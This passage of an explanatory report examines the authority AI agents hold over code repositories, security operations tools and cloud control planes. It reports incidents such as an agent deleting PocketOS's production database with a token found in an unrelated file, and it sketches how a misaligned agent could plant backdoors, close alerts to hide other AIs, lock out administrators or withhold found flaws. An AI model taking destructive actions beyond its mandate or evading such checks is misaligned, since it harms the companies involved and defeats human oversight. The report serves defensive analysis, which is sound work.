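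Direct checks of agent tools show a worse situation. Many agents reach outside tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard that relies on OAuth for authorisation. *Exposed by Design* (2026) audited 414 MCP servers on the open internet and found that 380 lacked OAuth. Most required no credential or used a fixed token, which was sometimes blank or easy to guess. Across a larger group of 640 internet-facing servers, the paper counted 687 tools that offered to run system commands for anyone who connected, without a credential. Servers inside company networks may be better protected.

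## Coding agents with access to repositories, build secrets and production

Programmers usually keep a company's code in a repository, a shared store that records every change. They make each change on a branch, a separate line of work that leaves the official version alone. When the change is ready, they open a pull request, asking colleagues to review it and merge it into the main branch, which holds the official version. An automated system called CI/CD (continuous integration and continuous delivery) then builds and tests the code and installs it in production, meaning the live servers that customers use and the data on them.

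Coding agents can now work at every stage of this route. An agent with more access than it needs can do less harm if a person checks each change before it reaches production, so it matters where current products still require that check.

### From an edit to a running program

Agents can edit files with little human approval. Anthropic's Claude Code often runs on the programmer's own computer, and its interactive sessions now start in auto mode. Anthropic says that in this mode a second model reviews the agent's actions and blocks those that go beyond the request or target unfamiliar systems. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex works in a sandbox with network access off by default. It asks before going outside the sandbox, and users can pass those requests to a reviewer agent. Codex also asks before making a destructive call to an outside tool, but only if the tool labels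 the call as destructive.

GitHub's Copilot cloud agent, which runs on remote machines, starts with much less access. According to GitHub's *Application card*, it can reach one repository and push changes to one branch, which can't be the main branch. It works behind a firewall in a temporary environment, and it can't read the build system's secrets unless someone adds them to the agent's settings. Each change lists the person who started the task and links to the session log. GitHub's command-line agent asks before modifying files, but users typically give it full permissions when they want it to work unattended.

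The Copilot cloud agent can't merge its own pull request. Microsoft's *Security, risks, and limitations of the Copilot Cloud Agent* explains that if a repository requires an approval, the person who asked the agent for the change can't supply it, so a second person has to approve it.

That second reviewer may no longer have to be a person. GitHub announced in *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) that administrators can let Copilot's approval count toward the number of approvals a repository requires. The setting is off by default, and administrators can limit it to certain files. A few days earlier, GitHub extended Copilot's automatic reviews to pull requests written by bots, including GitHub's own cloud agent. If Copilot's approval also counts for those pull requests, a repository that requires one approval could merge code that no person has read. GitHub says another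 feature, Agent Merge, has Copilot watch a pull request and fix whatever is blocking the merge, such as a failed test run.

By default, GitHub's build system doesn't run on the cloud agent's changes until a person with write access approves the run. Because waiting for approval slows the agent down, GitHub lets administrators remove this step (*Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows*, 2026). GitHub warns that without the approval step, unreviewed code may gain write access to the repository or access to the build system's secrets.

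Some agents can skip review and the build system and deploy code themselves. Railway, a cloud hosting company, offers a one-command setup that connects a coding agent to a customer's account, "signed in as you". In Railway's sample session, the agent puts an application online, adds a database, diagnoses a crash, edits the code and deploys it again. The user types requests but never approves a change. Railway's *Changelog #0306* (2026) added commands that let people and agents restore databases, switch a cluster to a different main server and manage backup schedules. A restore creates a separate copy and leaves the original in place, so at least that command is hard to misuse.

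### Why write access can amount to production access

A build system needs secrets, such as a key to the company's cloud account or a password for publishing software. It takes its instructions from the repository, which contains the tests it runs, the scripts that install other software and usually the workflow file that lists the steps. Anyone who can change those files can therefore choose what the build system does with its secrets.

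Suppose an agent can edit a shop's website but has no key to the servers. It can get the build system's cloud key by editing a test to send the key to an outside address when the build system runs the test. It could also change the workflow file so that the build system deploys the agent's branch. Security engineers call the build system here a confused deputy, a program tricked into using its authority for someone who lacks it.

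A coding agent may not need production credentials to reach customer data. Many companies automatically deploy whatever reaches the main branch, so an agent that gets a change merged changes what runs in production. If a company's website uses a password to read the customer database, code the agent adds to the website can use that password too. A reviewer might catch a few lines that copy customer records, but those lines would be harder to spot in a change of several thousand lines.

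The test in the example works only if the build system runs unreviewed code while it has access to valuable secrets. A company can block this route by requiring a person's approval before each build, or by keeping the deployment key out of any job that runs unmerged code. Branch protection rules, which set who may change a branch and what checks must come first, deal with the more direct route through the main branch. GitHub applies these rules to Copilot as it does to people, and suggests that a named team approve any edit to the files that configure its agents.

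These rules can have gaps. Until mid-2026, anyone with write access to a GitHub repository could dismiss a review that was blocking a merge, according to the newsletter Main Branch. Administrators can now choose who may do this. An agent running under an administrator's login may be able to turn the rules off.

### The PocketOS deletion

On 24 April 2026, Cursor, a commercial coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the production database of PocketOS. PocketOS is a small company that makes software for car rental firms to manage reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. The fullest account is *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, by the company's founder, Crane.

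The agent was doing a routine task in staging, a test version of the system that customers don't use, when it ran into a credential that didn't match. It tried to fix this by deleting a volume, a unit of storage that PocketOS rented from Railway. This required a token for Railway's programming interface, which the agent found in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it also worked for everything else in the account. The agent sent a single request, Railway carried it out without asking for confirmation, and the production data was gone in nine seconds. The backups attached to the volume seemed to be gone too.

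The latest backup that Crane could restore was three months old. On Saturday morning, customers arrived to collect cars from rental firms that had no record of their bookings, and Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild the bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still couldn't tell Crane whether it could recover the data. Railway had recovered the data by 27 April, apparently in full, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026).

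Crane complained that every Railway token was in effect a master key. In Railway's reply, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab said that narrower tokens existed, limited to one project or workspace, but conceded that the page for creating them didn't make the choice clear and that the easiest route produced a token with too much access. On either account, a customer could create a master key without realising it.

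They also differ on the backups. Crane wrote that Railway stored them in the volume itself, so deleting the volume destroyed them. Abdelwahab wrote that the deletion only made them look unavailable, and that Railway keeps separate disaster backups at another site. The recovery supports Abdelwahab's account that the data survived, but customers couldn't have known this from Railway's dashboard that weekend.

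Railway's dashboard already delayed deletions for 48 hours in case customers changed their minds, but its API deleted volumes immediately. Railway has now added the same delay to the API. It also steers agents toward a connection that uses short-lived tokens and a fixed set of tools. An agent could still bypass this connection with a token left in a file, just as the PocketOS agent bypassed its intended tools with a token it found on disk. Abdelwahab's claim that the connection makes it impossible for an agent to go rogue is therefore too strong.

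Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic by the time Railway recovered the data. Live Science had asked Anthropic for comment but had not received an answer when it published *"I violated every principle I was given"*.

Press coverage focused on the agent's reply when Crane asked why it had done this. The agent said it had guessed that the deletion would affect only staging, and it listed the rules it had broken, including one against destructive commands that the user hadn't requested. Live Science cautions against reading this as a confession, since models produce text that fits the conversation and tend to placate an upset user. The reply is therefore weak evidence about the cause. It is more informative that the rule against destructive commands was only a written instruction to the agent, which neither the token nor Railway's interface enforced.

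The deletion looks like a mistake, and nothing in either account suggests that the agent wanted to harm PocketOS. But a misaligned agent could have taken the same steps, none of which required exploiting a software flaw. The agent had permission to read files on the programmer's computer, and one of those files contained the key to production.

In an earlier incident, in July 2025, an agent from the coding platform Replit deleted a production database belonging to Jason Lemkin, a software investor, during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change anything. Fortune (2025) reported that Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called this unacceptable and said the company was automatically separating development databases from production ones. Lemkin's agent didn't have to search for a key, because the platform let an agent doing development work reach live data. Separate databases would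 prevent that access, but PocketOS already had a separate staging environment, and the token worked in both staging and production.

### Attacks through coding tools

People have also deliberately attacked the route from code to production, and two cases from the summer of 2025 involved coding agents. In July, an attacker used an overly permissive build-system token to get code into the repository for Amazon Q, Amazon's coding assistant. The code contained a prompt for the assistant to delete the user's files and cloud resources. Amazon released it in an official update to the assistant's extension for a popular code editor. Amazon said that a syntax error stopped the malicious code from running and that it harmed no customers.

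In August, attackers exploited a flaw in the automated workflows of Nx, a widely used build tool, and stole the token that its maintainers used to publish new versions. They then published versions that searched for passwords and keys on the computer of anyone who installed them. If the computer had a coding agent on it, the malware started the agent with its permission prompts switched off and told it to help with the search. The malware then posted the stolen data to public repositories under the victims' accounts.

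In both cases, one credential from a build system let the attackers reach a great many computers, because programmers install updates from suppliers they trust. The attackers were people who had to break in first, whereas a coding agent that works on a popular tool already has write access to its repository and might only need to get a harmful change past review.

### How much people still check

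Most of the evidence on how much agent-written code people read before release is indirect. GitHub wrote in a post of 30 November 2026, reproduced in Releasebot's *GitHub Release Notes* (2026), that human reviewers can't read every line of the growing volume of agent-written code, and that teams are using AI to help. GitHub has a commercial interest in automated review, but it also sees more pull requests than almost anyone.

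Better figures exist for another check, the approval of an agent's individual commands. Anthropic found that by June 2026, half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without approval. About 5 percent of users allowed every command. Another 43 percent allowed programs such as Python, which can do nearly anything a command can. A quarter of interactive sessions began with all permission checks bypassed.

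Users seem to pay more attention when an agent asks for one large decision. They rejected 39 percent of the plans Claude presented for approval, though they approve nearly all individual permission requests. Plans might be easier to reject, because a user can dislike an approach without thinking it dangerous. Still, the gap is some reason to have people review whole pull requests instead of single commands. Some companies already do this. Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, runs research agents overnight in auto mode and has finished pull requests to review by morning.

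Automated review may work better than approval by tired users. Anthropic looked through sessions that its safety systems had flagged to find serious harm the user hadn't explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a production database. It found such harm in 6.3 percent of the sessions where users approved actions by hand and in 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. A model graded the sessions, and the rates don't apply to ordinary use because all the sessions had been flagged. Users also chose their own mode, so some of the gap may come from differences in their work.

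Agents can widen access by mistake. An agent inside Anthropic was asked to set up read-only access to billing but chose a role with full administrative control of the cloud account. Anthropic's classifier blocked the change.

An automated reviewer is less reassuring if the concern is misalignment. By default, Claude Sonnet 5 checks Claude Code's actions, so the reviewer and the agent come from the same developer. The reviewer can catch a careless deletion, but Anthropic's training might have given both models the same fault.

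### What this access gives toward a takeover

Coding access is most useful to a misaligned AI for persistence. An agent can put a backdoor in software it helps write, and the company will keep running that software after cancelling the agent's credentials. Finding a few harmful lines among everything the agent has written could take weeks. The version history helps if the agent worked under its own name, because it records which changes the agent made.

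A coding agent's access can also supply some computing power. Build machines run whatever code the repository contains, and a cloud key lets its holder rent more servers, up to the account's spending limit. This budget might pay for a small rogue deployment but not for hundreds of thousands of copies, and a large bill would attract attention.

The agent would still need a model to run on those machines. Most companies use the strongest models through an online service and never hold the weights, so access to their code gives an agent no weights to copy. A company that runs an open-weight model on its own servers does have weights to copy, but anyone can download them. Coding agents at AI developers are an exception because those companies hold the weights of their own models.

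An agent's ability to mislead defenders depends on which software it maintains. It can weaken the logging in an application it works on, but it can't use that access to alter a security tool that a separate team runs from a separate account. Whether it can control essential systems depends on what the company's software does. The PocketOS deletion disrupted car rentals for a weekend. The same permissions at a firm that writes control software for power stations would matter far more, especially if its customers install updates automatically.

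Write access to code doesn't give an agent direct influence over people or control of physical force. If the software handles payments or personal records, the agent could obtain money or private information to use as leverage, but it would still have to persuade or threaten someone.

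## Security agents that may respond to attacks without asking

A coding agent usually can't alter the tools that a company's security team uses to watch it, but security agents work inside those tools. The team, known as a security operations centre or SOC, looks for attacks on the company's computers and tries to stop them. The main makers of security software now sell AI agents that do part of this work, and some of their products cut off machines and lock accounts without asking anyone.

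### What a security team controls

Endpoint software runs on each laptop and server, where it watches other programs and can stop them. This requires such deep access to the operating system that a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed millions of Windows computers in July 2024. The identity system holds an organization's accounts and determines who can log in to what. Firewalls control which traffic passes between networks. A central log system collects records from all of these and raises an alert when they match a suspicious pattern.

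Together, these tools hold about as much privileged access as a company can grant. According to Microsoft's setup guide, its identity security software by default acts as LocalSystem on the domain controller, the server that manages a Windows network's accounts. LocalSystem is the most powerful built-in account on a Windows machine, and whoever controls a domain controller effectively controls every account it manages.

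Security teams have adopted AI quickly and without much planning. *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights* (Crowley, 2026) reports a survey of 444 security staff for the SANS Institute, a training organisation. About 79 percent used AI or machine-learning tools, but only 36 percent had made them part of a defined workflow.

### One alert, from detection to response

Microsoft has published a timeline of an attack on QNET, a direct-selling company. An employee opened a malicious file, which used a legitimate Windows tool to fetch more code from the attacker's server. At 09:23:20 two detection systems flagged the activity. Software then compared the alerts, found no sign that the attack had spread, and at 09:25:02 selected isolation as the response. By 09:25:28 it had cut the employee's laptop off from everything except Microsoft's security services.

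The whole process took 128 seconds, including 102 to work out what was happening, and no analyst took part. Microsoft chose this case to advertise a new feature, so it doesn't show how often the product works this well.

Microsoft describes automatic attack disruption, the system that isolated the laptop, as a mixture of machine-learning methods, including decision trees and small specialised language models. It isn't a language-model agent of the kind that writes code. Agents built on large language models mostly work on triage, the stage between detection and response, which involves deciding whether an alert is a real attack.

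Microsoft's Security Alert Triage Agent starts whenever a supported alert appears. It gathers evidence, closes alerts it judges to be false alarms, and leaves those it judges to be real attacks open for an analyst. Google's triage agent searches the logs and returns a verdict with a confidence level. According to TechInformed, Google claims the agent has investigated more than 5 million alerts and cut a typical 30-minute analysis to 60 seconds.

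Security teams have long automated responses with playbooks, which are fixed lists of steps. A playbook might block an address whenever it appears on a list of known attackers. An analyst can read the rule and predict what it will do, but the rule fails in situations its author didn't foresee. SentinelOne, another security company, announced in August 2026 that its agent could choose the next step based on what an investigation had found. Prinos and Brush (2026), who work at the security firm Horizon3.ai, describe a similar shift in endpoint software, from rules that customers set to AI components that make their own decisions.

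Many companies will combine an agent that judges alerts with an automated playbook that acts on its verdicts. Google Cloud's *Agentic Automation* explains how to build a playbook that isolates a machine or blocks a user when the agent returns a verdict of "true positive", and closes the alert when the agent is highly confident that it is false. The agent needs no permission to isolate machines, but it still determines which ones the playbook isolates, so a list of the agent's permissions would understate its authority.

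### What runs without approval

The actions a security team can take differ in how much authority they need and how easily someone can reverse them.

| Action | Effect | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Closing an alert | Takes it off the list that analysts work through | Reopen it, if anyone notices |
| Isolating a machine | Cuts it off from the network | Release it from the security console |
| Disabling an account | Locks its user out wherever the account works | Re-enable it from a working administrator account |
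| Changing a firewall rule | Blocks or admits traffic for every machine behind the firewall | Restore the old rule, though data that has already left is gone |
| Deleting files | Destroys data or programs | Restore them from a backup, if there is one |

Closing an alert takes the least authority and is technically the easiest action to reverse. It may still be the most useful to a misaligned AI, because nobody has a reason to look at a closed alert again, whereas the owner of a disabled account soon complains.

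Microsoft's products do the most without approval. Its attack disruption feature can disable accounts and isolate machines on its own, although isolation is still in preview and covers only workstations. Microsoft said that an earlier feature, which contains suspicious users, was "on by default", and it recommends leaving attack disruption enabled. A related feature, predictive shielding, tries to predict where an attacker will go next and restricts credentials in advance, including those of the administrators who control the whole network.

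An administrator must set up the triage agent, which then closes supported alerts without approval. Microsoft first built it for emails that employees report as suspicious, and says more than 90 percent of those are false alarms in most organisations.

CrowdStrike's agents take no automated response actions by default, according to its *Agentic AI for the modern SOC*, and its ready-made agents only produce information and recommendations. Customers have to configure and approve any action that would change their systems, which would include changing firewall rules or deleting files. Google's customers must opt in before they can put an agent in a playbook, and they can add an approval step for sensitive actions. SentinelOne also lets customers decide where its agent acts alone.

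Palo Alto Networks' *Agentic Assistant security* says that sensitive actions "never run automatically". But the company's *Get Started with Cortex AgentiX* says customers can mark actions as sensitive themselves, so this protection depends on which actions are marked. Once someone approves, the company's agents can act through other vendors' products as well as its own. A press release carried by GulfTech News describes one agent that isolates machines through any major brand of endpoint software and another that manages firewalls, including those of other manufacturers.

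These defaults are weak evidence of what customers have since switched on. SentinelOne says its agent handles more than 8,500 critical investigations a day, but doesn't say how many end in an automatic response.

### How often the software is right

Microsoft says it keeps the precision of its containment actions at 99 percent or higher, meaning at most one in a hundred is a mistake. CrowdStrike says its triage agent agrees with the company's expert analysts more than 98 percent of the time.

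Neither figure shows how many attacks the software misses. If a company gets 1,000 alerts, of which 10 are real attacks, an agent that closed every alert as a false alarm would agree with a perfect analyst 99 percent of the time but miss every attack. A system can also achieve high precision by responding only to the most obvious attacks.

In a survey of 536 IT and security professionals, 63 percent had found significant shortcomings in how AI detects or responds to threats, up from 45 percent a year earlier (Bromiley, 2026, *2026 SANS AI Survey Insights*). About two thirds said an AI security tool had misled their team at least once in the past year, and 22 percent said this had happened more than ten times. The increase in reported shortcomings may come from heavier use rather than worse tools, because the share of organisations using AI for security rose from 50 to 78 percent over the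 same year.

Respondents to the survey also said which decisions they would trust AI to make with no human involved. 49 percent chose classifying threats, 37 percent chose incident response, and 30 percent chose confirming that a threat is real, a judgement that automatic responses depend on. Yet 39 percent already used AI for automated incident response.

These are opinions. A security vendor sponsored the survey, and Bromiley works for another vendor. But few organisations have better evidence, since only 25 percent of respondents tracked the share of real threats their AI caught. An agent that deliberately let through one attack in a thousand would be very hard to tell from one that was slightly unreliable.

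*Autonomous Defense Induced Disruption* (Enriquez, 2026), a student paper for the SANS Institute, tested whether an attacker could turn automatic defences against their owner. According to CSO Online's *Microsoft previews automatic device isolation in Defender for Endpoint* (2026), Enriquez built a test network with 18 accounts and imitated an attacker working through several of them. Microsoft's software disabled all 18, including the domain administrator's, which left nobody able to get into the network's account system.

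Enriquez also describes a real incident from spring 2025. An employee typed a password into a fake website, and within minutes the same software had disabled the account and restricted logins on several devices. The analysts didn't realise their own defences had imposed the restrictions, so they mistook them for a spreading attack and called in the security leadership. One laboratory network isn't enough to tell how common such failures are. Microsoft declined to comment on the paper.

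### Is there time to ask a person?

The main argument for letting software act alone is that attacks have become too fast for people. CrowdStrike reports that the fastest criminal intruder of 2025 took 27 seconds to move from the first machine to another. Robert Enderle, an IT consultant, told CSO Online that by the time an analyst sees a warning, the attacker may already be encrypting files. Microsoft also says that 42 percent of alerts go uninvestigated because teams lack the capacity, and SentinelOne points out that attacks happen on weekends too.

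These figures come from companies that sell automated defenses, and 27 seconds is the record, not a typical time. Even automated defenses can be too slow for an attack that fast, since Microsoft's software needed 128 seconds at QNET. Attacks on a whole network take longer. The fastest AI attack on the UK AI Security Institute's hardest test network took more than five hours, long enough for a person to approve many requests. Speed is a strong reason to isolate one laptop immediately, but a much weaker reason to lock out every administrator or to close alerts automatically. Closing alerts could wait for a person without letting an attack spread, and the case for automating it rests on the shortage of analysts.

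Critics worry that attackers could exploit this authority, and a misaligned agent could use it too. Microsoft's triage agent handles alerts for possible log tampering, disabled security tools and suspiciously terminated security processes. A misaligned AI trying to hide would probably set off these alerts. If the agent handling them were also misaligned, it could mark them as false alarms.

Vendors reply that people can check the agents' work. Microsoft's agent tags each case it handles and writes out its reasoning, and SentinelOne says customers can trace and override every action. But companies buy these agents because nobody has time to read all the alerts, and the explanation comes from the agent being checked. A second, separate system is a better check. In Bromiley's survey, 41 percent of respondents ran AI analyses in parallel with traditional tools.

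Using a second AI system to check the first helps less if both use the same model. SentinelOne's *The Agentic SOC* says the company's security agent relies partly on Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT models, which also power many coding agents. Claude could therefore be assessing an alert about a coding agent that also runs on Claude.

An agent could also lock out the people trying to stop it. Johannes Ullrich, the SANS Institute's dean of research, told CSO Online that attackers can use poorly configured automatic defences to disrupt administrators' accounts and delay a response. Microsoft says security teams can reverse any automatic action and exempt chosen accounts. But reversing an action requires an administrator who can still log in, and in Enriquez's test none could. Exemptions would solve that, but Microsoft's documentation advises against them because the software can't contain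 an exempt account if an attacker steals it.

A limit on how many accounts the software can disable in an hour would probably solve most of this problem. It would have stopped the laboratory failure after the first few accounts while still letting the software contain an ordinary attack. Enriquez recommends similar safeguards, including special treatment for powerful accounts. These safeguards can only work against a misaligned agent if they are outside its control.

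### Giving defenders the best hacking models

Some AI developers want defenders to have the strongest models before attackers do. In April 2026 Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations access to its most advanced model at the time, the unreleased Claude Mythos Preview. Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune that the company feared the model would make large AI-driven cyberattacks more likely.

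The launch partners Anthropic lists include four of the companies whose security agents are described above (CrowdStrike, Google, Microsoft and Palo Alto Networks), as well as Amazon Web Services, Apple, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. According to *Anthropic launches Project Glasswing for cyber defence* (Tarre, 2026), they could use this access to scan their own systems and open-source software, and Anthropic offered up to $100 million in credits to pay for it.

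By June, the first 50 or so partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced that about 150 more organisations would join. The model had already found flaws in every major operating system and web browser.

Scanning code requires far less access than running a security operations centre. The model has to read the code and perhaps run a test copy, but it doesn't need access to anyone's live network. The danger comes from what it learns, because a misaligned model could report most of the flaws it found and leave out a few. Its developers would have trouble noticing, since nobody knows how many flaws the code contained. To exploit one later, the model would need to retain the information or find the flaw again, and it would also need a route to the vulnerable machines. There is no sign that Mythos Preview withheld any flaws. Scanning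 is already useful, because once a partner repairs a flaw, no human or AI attacker can use it.

### What a misaligned security agent could do

This access contributes most to one of the six takeover requirements, disabling or misleading defenders. A triage agent could hide the activity of other AI systems by closing the alerts they cause. An agent that can also disable accounts could slow down the people who would otherwise shut those systems off. It would do best to disable accounts rarely, because a mass lockout would make it obvious that something is wrong and lead the company to disconnect machines by hand.

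The access also helps with persistence, because a security agent has to run all the time and its credentials therefore tend to last. Companies can run Microsoft's triage agent under an ordinary user account, and Microsoft recommends giving that account a distant expiry date. Such an account can't use just-in-time access, which doesn't support long-running background work. Microsoft recommends using a purpose-built agent identity instead, with only the permissions the job needs.

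Security agents mostly can't control essential systems. An agent that isolates machines can stop a hospital's or a utility's computers from working together, but it can't run the hospital or the power station. Many security teams don't even monitor industrial equipment. In Crowley's survey, only 16 percent said their SOC covered all of their organisation's at-risk industrial and other "smart" systems, and 29 percent said it covered some.

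Endpoint software reaches thousands of machines, and some products let responders run commands on them remotely. An agent with that permission could put small programs on all of them, though office laptops are poorly suited to running a large model. The agent would have access to model weights only if the company stores some. Microsoft's triage agent needs permission to read employees' email to judge suspicious messages, and an AI looking for someone to blackmail or deceive could learn a good deal from it.

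## Agents that run cloud and IT systems, and how fast their authority is growing

Office laptops are poorly suited to running a large AI model, but a cloud account can supply as many suitable machines as its owner will pay for. Companies manage rented servers through the cloud control plane, the interface for creating, changing and deleting everything they rent. Each request names an action and a resource, and the provider checks the sender's permissions before carrying it out, usually within seconds. The same interface controls networks, backups, encryption keys and the permissions of the account's other users.

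The administrator of one server can read its files and stop its programs. An administrator of the control plane can delete that server along with its disk, or copy the disk and read the copy on another machine without logging in to the original server. They can also open the network to outsiders, switch off logging, issue new keys and order several hundred more machines. The server's own administrator can't prevent any of this. An agent deleted PocketOS's production database with a single request of this kind, without needing to log in to the database.

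Companies can limit the damage by dividing their work among several accounts and keeping backups in one that everyday administrators can't reach. Providers also cap how many machines a customer can rent without requesting a higher limit. Even so, an agent's rights over a cloud account are relevant to more of the six takeover requirements than a coding or security agent's access is. They can give an AI computing power and places to hide copies of itself, and let it turn off the logs that defenders rely on and shut down whatever runs in the account. The AI would still need to obtain model weights.

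### What operations agents may do

When a website slows down or stops, an operations agent reads logs and settings to find the cause, proposes a repair and sometimes carries it out. Amazon Web Services (AWS) at first built its DevOps Agent's tools so that they couldn't alter a customer's resources, apart from opening tickets and support cases, according to its security documentation from that period. AWS listed this restriction first among its protections against prompt injection. Other people can write to the logs and labels the agent reads, but an instruction hidden there could do little harm while the agent couldn't alter those resources.

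On 25 August 2026 the agent gained the ability to make changes. *I tried executing a mitigation plan using resource change operations* (Takayama, 2026), a post on the blog of the consultancy Classmethod, explains that the feature is off by default and that a customer has to assign the agent a role and then switch the feature on. The policy for the ready-made role, AWS's *AIDevOpsAgentActionsPolicy* (2026), allows every action on every resource outside nine families of services, which mostly handle accounts, identities and credentials. The services where customers store passwords and encryption keys are not in those nine families, so the policy allows actions on them.

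In practice, the agent never uses all of this access at once. It pauses before each change and asks an operator to approve it. If the operator approves and the operation is on a list that AWS maintains, AWS issues a temporary credential that covers only that operation on that resource. The agent also refuses to delete resources or loosen the boundaries on its own permissions, even if the operator tells it to.

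Takayama tested the agent by removing the network rule that let an application reach its database. The agent found the fault and planned a repair, but the repair failed because AWS's list of permitted actions didn't include restoring that kind of rule, even though the role allowed it. In a second test, the agent added a missing network route after Takayama pressed "Approve", and the application recovered. A misaligned AI in this position would have far less authority than the policy's text suggests, provided that AWS's software enforces the limits and the operator reads the requests.

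Microsoft's equivalent, Azure SRE Agent, has a wider reach. Microsoft says the agent can run any command that customers could run themselves from Azure's command line, though each command still needs the right permission. If the agent lacks a permission, it can ask an administrator to let it use theirs for one operation. It also connects to AWS and Google Cloud.

Microsoft's *Run Modes* describes two settings. In Review mode the agent proposes a change and waits for an administrator to approve it, while in Autonomous mode it acts and reports afterwards. New agents start in Review, but scheduled tasks default to Autonomous. So do incident response plans, which customers write to tell the agent how to handle particular alarms. Review mode covers only changes to Azure infrastructure, so the agent can send emails or query outside data without approval unless a customer adds rules against it.

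These defaults used to be stricter. In an earlier version of Microsoft's *Run modes*, incident response plans defaulted to Review, and no plan or task could run autonomously unless the customer changed an agent-wide setting that also defaulted to Review. That setting now applies only to plans and tasks that have no mode of their own. Microsoft gives no reason for the change. It still recommends Review for production incidents and security alerts, so accepting the default for a production system goes against Microsoft's advice.

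### The Kiro interruption

In mid-December 2025, AWS Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their cloud spending, stopped working in one of AWS's two regions in mainland China. The Financial Times later reported that the interruption lasted 13 hours and that Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, caused it. According to CRN's *AWS Outage Was ‘Not AI’ Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms*, the newspaper reported that Kiro decided to "delete and re-create the environment". TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools* notes that the Financial Times relied on four unnamed people and that Amazon never published its internal report.

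Amazon replied that the cause was user error, not AI. It said that a misconfigured role had given too much access, and that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or a manual change. It called the event brief and extremely limited, affecting one service in one of 39 regions, with no inquiries from customers. Amazon neither confirmed nor denied in that statement that Kiro had deleted the environment. It told CRN that Kiro requests authorisation before acting. If so, someone either approved the deletion or had set Kiro up not to ask, and Amazon hasn't said which.

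The Decoder reports that several Amazon employees described a second incident, involving Amazon Q Developer, another of the company's AI tools. A senior AWS employee said engineers had let the agent work without intervention, and called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable". Amazon says the claim that a second event affected AWS is entirely false. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1442* covers only the December interruption and gives both versions of it.

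The two accounts of the December incident conflict less than the headlines suggest. In both, an AI tool was in use, and neither rules out that the role had too much access. Amazon is right that a person with the same role could have done the same damage, and a narrower role would have prevented it whoever made the decision. But the role's permissions don't explain the choice to delete a working environment to fix a fault. If the Financial Times is right, the agent made that choice. Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for production access, which suggests it no longer thought one engineer's supervision was enough.

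### Power, water and telecoms

Operational technology is the equipment and software that controls physical processes, for example by operating pumps, turbines and valves. The fullest official guidance on AI in these systems is *Principles for the secure integration of artificial intelligence in operational technology*, published in December 2025. The American and Australian cybersecurity agencies, CISA and ASD's ACSC, led the work, with agencies from Canada, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand and the United Kingdom.

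The guidance sorts uses of AI by their distance from the machinery. Level 0 is sensors and motors, level 1 is the controllers that drive them, level 2 is control-room systems, level 3 is site-wide systems, and levels 4 and 5 are ordinary business networks. Predictive models trained for one job are typically used at levels 0 to 3. Large language models, and the agents built on them, are typically used at levels 4 and 5, often with data that the company has exported from the plant.

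Most of the listed uses are advisory. In the guidance's worked example, a model predicts that a generator will fail within 30 days, and people decide when to service it. The main risk the guidance considers is that they replace equipment too early. Models have direct control at level 1, where some controllers run small models that balance loads or keep equipment in a safe state. Those models can't do anything else, because they have no other tools. The agencies say language models "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions.

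The same distinction between advice and control applies to water systems, where software might warn staff of a failing pump or set the chlorine dose itself. Google moved from advice to control in its own data centres, where DeepMind's system first recommended cooling settings to staff and from 2018 applied them directly. A local control system checked each instruction against safety limits, and operators could take over at any time. This was also a narrow predictive system, and it shows that a company may give software control once its advice has proved useful.

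A general-purpose agent could probably get closest to direct control in telecoms, because engineers configure much of a phone network through software, as they do a cloud account. The industry association TM Forum grades networks from level 0, run by hand, to level 5, fully autonomous. A network can reach a high level through conventional automation, without a language model running it.

The guidance offers advice that utilities are free to ignore, and it does not survey what they have deployed. Its table mixes established uses with potential ones. But the guidance provides no evidence that language-model agents already run power stations or waterworks. The scenario in which American utilities hand the grid to AI systems still depends on a decision they have not made.

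An agent on the business network could do harm without controlling any physical equipment. In 2021, Colonial Pipeline shut down its fuel pipeline after ransomware hit its business computers. The agencies also warn that staff who rely on AI may lose the skills to run equipment by hand. In a takeover, people could take a plant back from an AI only if someone still knew how to operate it.

### Four kinds of growth

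Claims that agents are gaining authority can mean that there are more agents, that they work longer on their own, that people check fewer of their actions, or that they hold stronger permissions. A company could double its number of agents without giving any of them a new permission.

According to Anthropic, the share of GitHub projects that coding agents work on has more than doubled since late 2025.

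The best data on how long agents work unattended are in Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which timed how long Claude Code worked before it finished, asked a question or was interrupted. The typical stretch was about 45 seconds and hardly changed. The longest one in a thousand grew from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026, then fell back somewhat as new users arrived. Because the increase was smooth across model releases, Anthropic thinks growing trust and more ambitious tasks were partly responsible. The data cover interactive sessions, not agents that companies run without a user present.

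People also approve fewer actions in advance as they gain experience. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code act without any approval in about 20 percent of sessions, compared with over 40 percent for users who had reached 750. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a change from approving each step to watching and stepping in when needed. That is a reasonable way to supervise code, which can be corrected later, but a poor one for a control plane, where a deletion like the one at PocketOS takes only seconds.

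In August 2026, Anthropic reported that 62 percent of users had at some point bypassed permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for commands. The same month, it made auto mode the default for most subscribers, which probably moved more decisions from people to software than months of growing trust had. When the mode's classifier blocks an action, Claude usually finds a safer way to proceed or asks the user for permission. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approvals.

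The classifier has stopped at least one serious accident in the cloud. An agent inside Anthropic tried to kill processes across roughly two thousand groups of running programs and had queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs on hundreds of chips. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

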